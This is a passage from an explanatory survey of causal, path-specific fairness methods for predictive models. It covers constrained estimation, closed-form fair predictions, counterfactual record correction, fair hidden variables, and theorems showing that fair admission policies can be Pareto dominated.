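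The constraint is also only as reliable as the estimator used to impose it. In a simulation with a true direct effect of about 3, Nabi and Shpitser used the plug-in estimator with a wrong outcome model to constrain the estimated effect to between −0.5 and 0.5. When they re-estimated the effect with the triply robust estimator, it was still 3.07, so the constraint had not removed the discrimination.

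If a recanting witness or a hidden common cause blocks the effect, step 1 fails. Nabi and Shpitser then suggest three options:

- Measure the hidden cause, or find good proxies for it. This does not help with a recanting witness that is already in the data.
- Constrain a larger effect that is identified and includes the unfair paths. This limits the unfair effect only if all the included paths push the outcome in the same direction.
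- Constrain bounds on the effect.

The condition on the larger effect can easily fail. Suppose a developer wants to remove the harm along A→L→Y and constrains the joint effect of both paths through schooling. The earlier bounds allow the effect along A→L→M→Y to be positive, so a joint effect of zero could combine a harm along one path with an equal gain along the other. Nabi and Shpitser reject another proposal, deleting arrows from the graph until the effect becomes identified. They call this "redefining success", because a prediction that is fair in an altered graph need not be fair in the real world.

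### A formula for the constrained prediction

Searching for the best model under a constraint can be slow, and it limits the method to particular kinds of model. Nabi, Hejazi and colleagues (2024), in *Statistical learning for constrained functional parameters in infinite-dimensional models*, show that in many cases a formula gives the answer directly. They multiply the constraint by a number λ (a Lagrange multiplier), add it to the prediction error, and minimize the sum. At the minimum, any small change to a prediction changes the two terms by equal and opposite amounts.

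For squared error and an effect that is a weighted average of the predictions, this condition gives

fair prediction = ordinary prediction − effect × D / E[D²].

Here "effect" is the unfair effect in the ordinary predictions, and D is the weight that the effect gives to a person's prediction. For the direct effect in the hiring example, with half of the applicants in each group, D is −2 for everyone in the reference group. In group 1, it is 2 times the ratio of how common the applicant's record is in the reference group to how common it is in group 1. The average of D² is 4.77, and the effect is −0.100. The predictions become:

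| Record | Reference group, before and after | Group 1, before and after | Remaining difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| schooling and experience | 0.800 → 0.758 | 0.700 → 0.784 | +0.026 |
| schooling only | 0.300 → 0.258 | 0.200 → 0.231 | −0.027 |
| experience only | 0.300 → 0.258 | 0.200 → 0.256 | −0.002 |
| neither | 0.100 → 0.058 | 0.000 → 0.021 | −0.037 |

The remaining differences average zero, as required, when weighted by how common each record is in the reference group. But group 1 applicants with neither schooling nor experience still lose 0.037 because of their group, while those with both now gain 0.026. The formula raises predictions most for applicants with both because their record is twice as common in the reference group, so each change to their predictions does the most to close the average gap. Kusner and colleagues warned about this weakness of average constraints, which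 arises here from the most accurate way of meeting one.

Unlike the constrained likelihood method, the formula uses each applicant's own schooling and experience. Any learning method can supply the ordinary predictions and the weights. But Nabi and colleagues assume that the data distribution determines the constraint, so if a recanting witness prevents the unfair effect from being identified, the developer can use the formula only after adding assumptions that identify it.

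### Correcting each person's record

Chiappa and Gillam correct the applicant's record before making a prediction, and leave the model of the world unconstrained. Suppose schooling is measured in years, and being in group 1 reduces everyone's schooling by two years. If the arrow A→L is unfair, the correction adds two years to the schooling of every applicant in group 1. An applicant with unusually many years of schooling for the group still has unusually many after the correction.

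The general version works as follows:

1. Fit a causal model with a hidden variable for each recorded variable that needs correction. The hidden variable stands for whatever the model's other causes of that variable do not explain.
2. Estimate a new applicant's hidden variables from their record.
3. Recalculate the affected variables with A at its reference value along the unfair arrows, and keep the hidden variables unchanged.
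4. Predict from the corrected record. Repeat this for several hundred plausible values of the hidden variables and average the predictions.

The first step uses neural networks, so the relationships need not be linear. However, if the model misses part of group's influence, the hidden variables absorb that part and the correction does not remove it. Chiappa and Gillam therefore add a training penalty that pushes the hidden variables toward the same distribution in each group.

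On the Adult data, with the same unfair paths as before, they switched on the penalty after 5,000 training steps:

| Training steps | Accuracy without correction | Accuracy with correction |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 82.9% | 81.7% |
| 8,000 | 82.9% | 80.2% |
| 15,000 | 82.7% | 79.4% |
| 20,000 | 80.6% | 74.0% |

At 5,000 steps, the hidden variable for marital status still differed greatly between men and women, so the model with 81.7% accuracy was not fair. By 15,000 steps, most of this difference had gone, and accuracy was still well above the 72% that Nabi and Shpitser reached. That advantage disappeared with more training, and Chiappa and Gillam could not tell whether the penalty itself was destroying useful information.

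They had a clearer target in a test on admissions data for 4,526 Berkeley applicants, to which they added artificial discrimination against women. A model that used only department choice, the fair path, was 67.9% accurate, while one that also used sex was 71.6% accurate. Their corrected predictions were 67.1% accurate, close to the fair model. On a dataset of 1,000 German loan applicants, correction did not reduce accuracy by the end of training, when it was 76.0% with or without correction. The test set had only 300 people, though, so a small loss would have been hard to detect.

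A recanting witness would not prevent this kind of correction. To correct only the path A→L→Y, a developer could give the predictor the corrected schooling but leave the applicant's experience unchanged. The model gives both levels of schooling for the same person because its hidden variable encodes an assumption about how L(0) and L(1) are paired.

In the earlier example, an applicant in group 1 did not finish school. If the hidden variable ranks everyone in the same order in both groups, the applicant's corrected record will show a diploma with probability one third. If it makes L(0) and L(1) independent, the probability is 60%. Both models fit the records perfectly, and in both the hidden variable has the same distribution in each group, so the penalty cannot be used to choose between them.

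### Building on fair hidden variables

Loftus and colleagues object that both earlier approaches leave it unclear in what sense the resulting predictions are the best available. They suggest finding inputs that are already fair and training any predictor on them in the usual way. If schooling is a fair input but experience partly reflects unfair refusals by earlier employers, the steps are:

1. Fit an equation for experience in terms of group, schooling and a hidden variable.
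2. For each applicant, calculate the experience they would have in each group with their actual schooling.
3. Train a predictor on schooling, the hidden variable and both values of experience, and leave out group.

One of the two values of experience is the applicant's actual value. The predictor is still fair because it always uses the reference group value in one place and the group 1 value in the other, and moving the applicant to the other group along the unfair paths changes neither value.

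There is no recanting witness here, so the average effect along A→M→Y would be identified even without an equation for experience. But this method is meant to be fair to each individual, so it needs both M(0, l) and M(1, l) for the same person and has to assume how they are related. If only one of the two paths through schooling were unfair, the developer would also need such an equation for schooling. Loftus and colleagues defend these assumptions by arguing that stating them as explicit equations opens them to criticism, and that later studies may be able to measure the hidden variables.

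### Do fair policies leave people worse off?

A more fundamental objection is that even a perfectly fair model may lead to bad decisions. In *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences*, Nilforoshan, Gaebler and colleagues (2022) study a college that can admit only a limited share of applicants. A policy gives each applicant a probability of admission based on their record X, which includes their group. W is either the full record or a coarser summary of it. The policy is path-specifically fair if, among applicants with the same W, changing their group along the unfair paths would not change the average chance of admission.

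Their first theorem concerns decision-makers who disagree about how much diversity matters but agree on which applicants are worth admitting at all and on how to rank applicants within each group. The theorem states that, for almost every distribution of applicants, any path-specifically fair policy is strongly Pareto dominated, meaning that there is some other policy within the same admissions limit that all of these decision-makers prefer. "Almost every" is used in its mathematical sense, so exceptions exist but are as rare as drawing one exact number at random from a continuous range.

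The theorem requires W to take a finite number of values, at least two of which occur in every group. The value of admitting an applicant must vary continuously, so that large blocks of applicants do not tie, and some applicants in every group must be worth admitting. As stated, the theorem therefore does not cover a single constraint on the population average, such as the one in our table.

The result holds because efficient policies admit everyone above a cutoff, which can differ between groups. With two groups, the limit on admissions means that choosing one cutoff determines the other. But fairness imposes conditions in several subgroups at once, and a slight change in the distribution of applicants usually breaks one of them.

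Their second theorem applies when W is the full record, the record has finitely many possible values, and each of them occurs. Let Z be any part of the record that does not change when group changes along the unfair paths. Suppose that if people with a given record had been in another group, they would have had a positive probability of having any other record with the same Z. Then a fair policy can depend only on Z.

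We can see why in the hiring example, where Z is schooling and an employer chooses whom to interview. We again forbid the direct path and A→M→Y. Among applicants who finished school, consider the kind with the highest chance of an interview. Fairness requires this chance to equal the average chance of the applicants they might have been in the other group, some with experience and some without. None of those chances can be higher than this one, so their average can equal it only if they all do. Repeating the argument from that group shows that everyone who finished school must have the same chance. The employer therefore has to ignore experience completely, even though only part of the difference in experience is due to group.

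This conclusion would still hold for the employer even if group 1 membership never helped anyone gain experience. The second theorem's condition would then fail, but a group 1 applicant without experience might still have had it if they had been in the reference group. That possibility is enough to link the interview chances.

In the admissions example of Nilforoshan and colleagues, race affects educational opportunities, which affect test scores both directly and through academic preparation. Only the direct path from opportunities to test scores is unfair, so opportunities are a recanting witness. The college sees only race and test score, and the best fair policy admits every applicant with the same probability, whatever their score. In a simulation with 100,000 applicants, other policies produced both more graduates and more students from the disadvantaged group. The paper's theorems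 take the distribution of counterfactuals as known, so they would hold even if someone solved the identification problem.

The main exception is a world where changing group shifts everyone's score by the same amount. A policy can then be fair if its cutoffs for the groups differ by that amount. Nilforoshan and colleagues consider such uniform shifts unlikely in practice, but the level 3 models of Kusner and colleagues assume them. Those models can therefore use test scores and still satisfy the definition, because the theorem depends on the shift varying between people. At level 2, the hidden trait is uncertain, and a prediction is fair only if we treat the trait itself as the input. But the prediction an applicant actually receives depends on their record, which would have been different in the other group.

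Defenders can reply that the objection treats a constraint on predictions as a complete rule for decisions. Silva, writing mainly in response to other critics, argues that counterfactual fairness limits which information a predictor may use but leaves other choices open. A college could rank applicants by fair predictions and then reserve places for students from particular backgrounds. It could also use ordinary predictions first to screen out extreme cases. This answers the claim that fairness forces a college to give up diversity. But the final admissions rule may violate counterfactual fairness even if the predictions satisfy it, so this reply doesn't show that a fair decision rule can be efficient.

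The theorems also count only certain benefits. In the admissions example, decision-makers care about graduation and diversity, so someone who also values equal treatment for its own sake might prefer the fair policy. The better alternatives use different cutoffs for different groups, and Loftus and colleagues note that treating otherwise similar people differently by group is illegal in some cases. Kusner and colleagues hope, but do not show, that fair decisions may change the outcomes themselves over time. For example, if banks lent fairly to women, more businesses owned by women might succeed, and customers might become less prejudiced against them.

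Silva considers the worry that a fair prediction may not help the applicant. A business owner whose customers are prejudiced is more likely to default, and a loan based on a fair prediction could leave that person in debt. Silva suggests remedies outside the model. Public funds or tax incentives could cover part of the cost of failure, and universities could make it easier for struggling students to transfer to another program.
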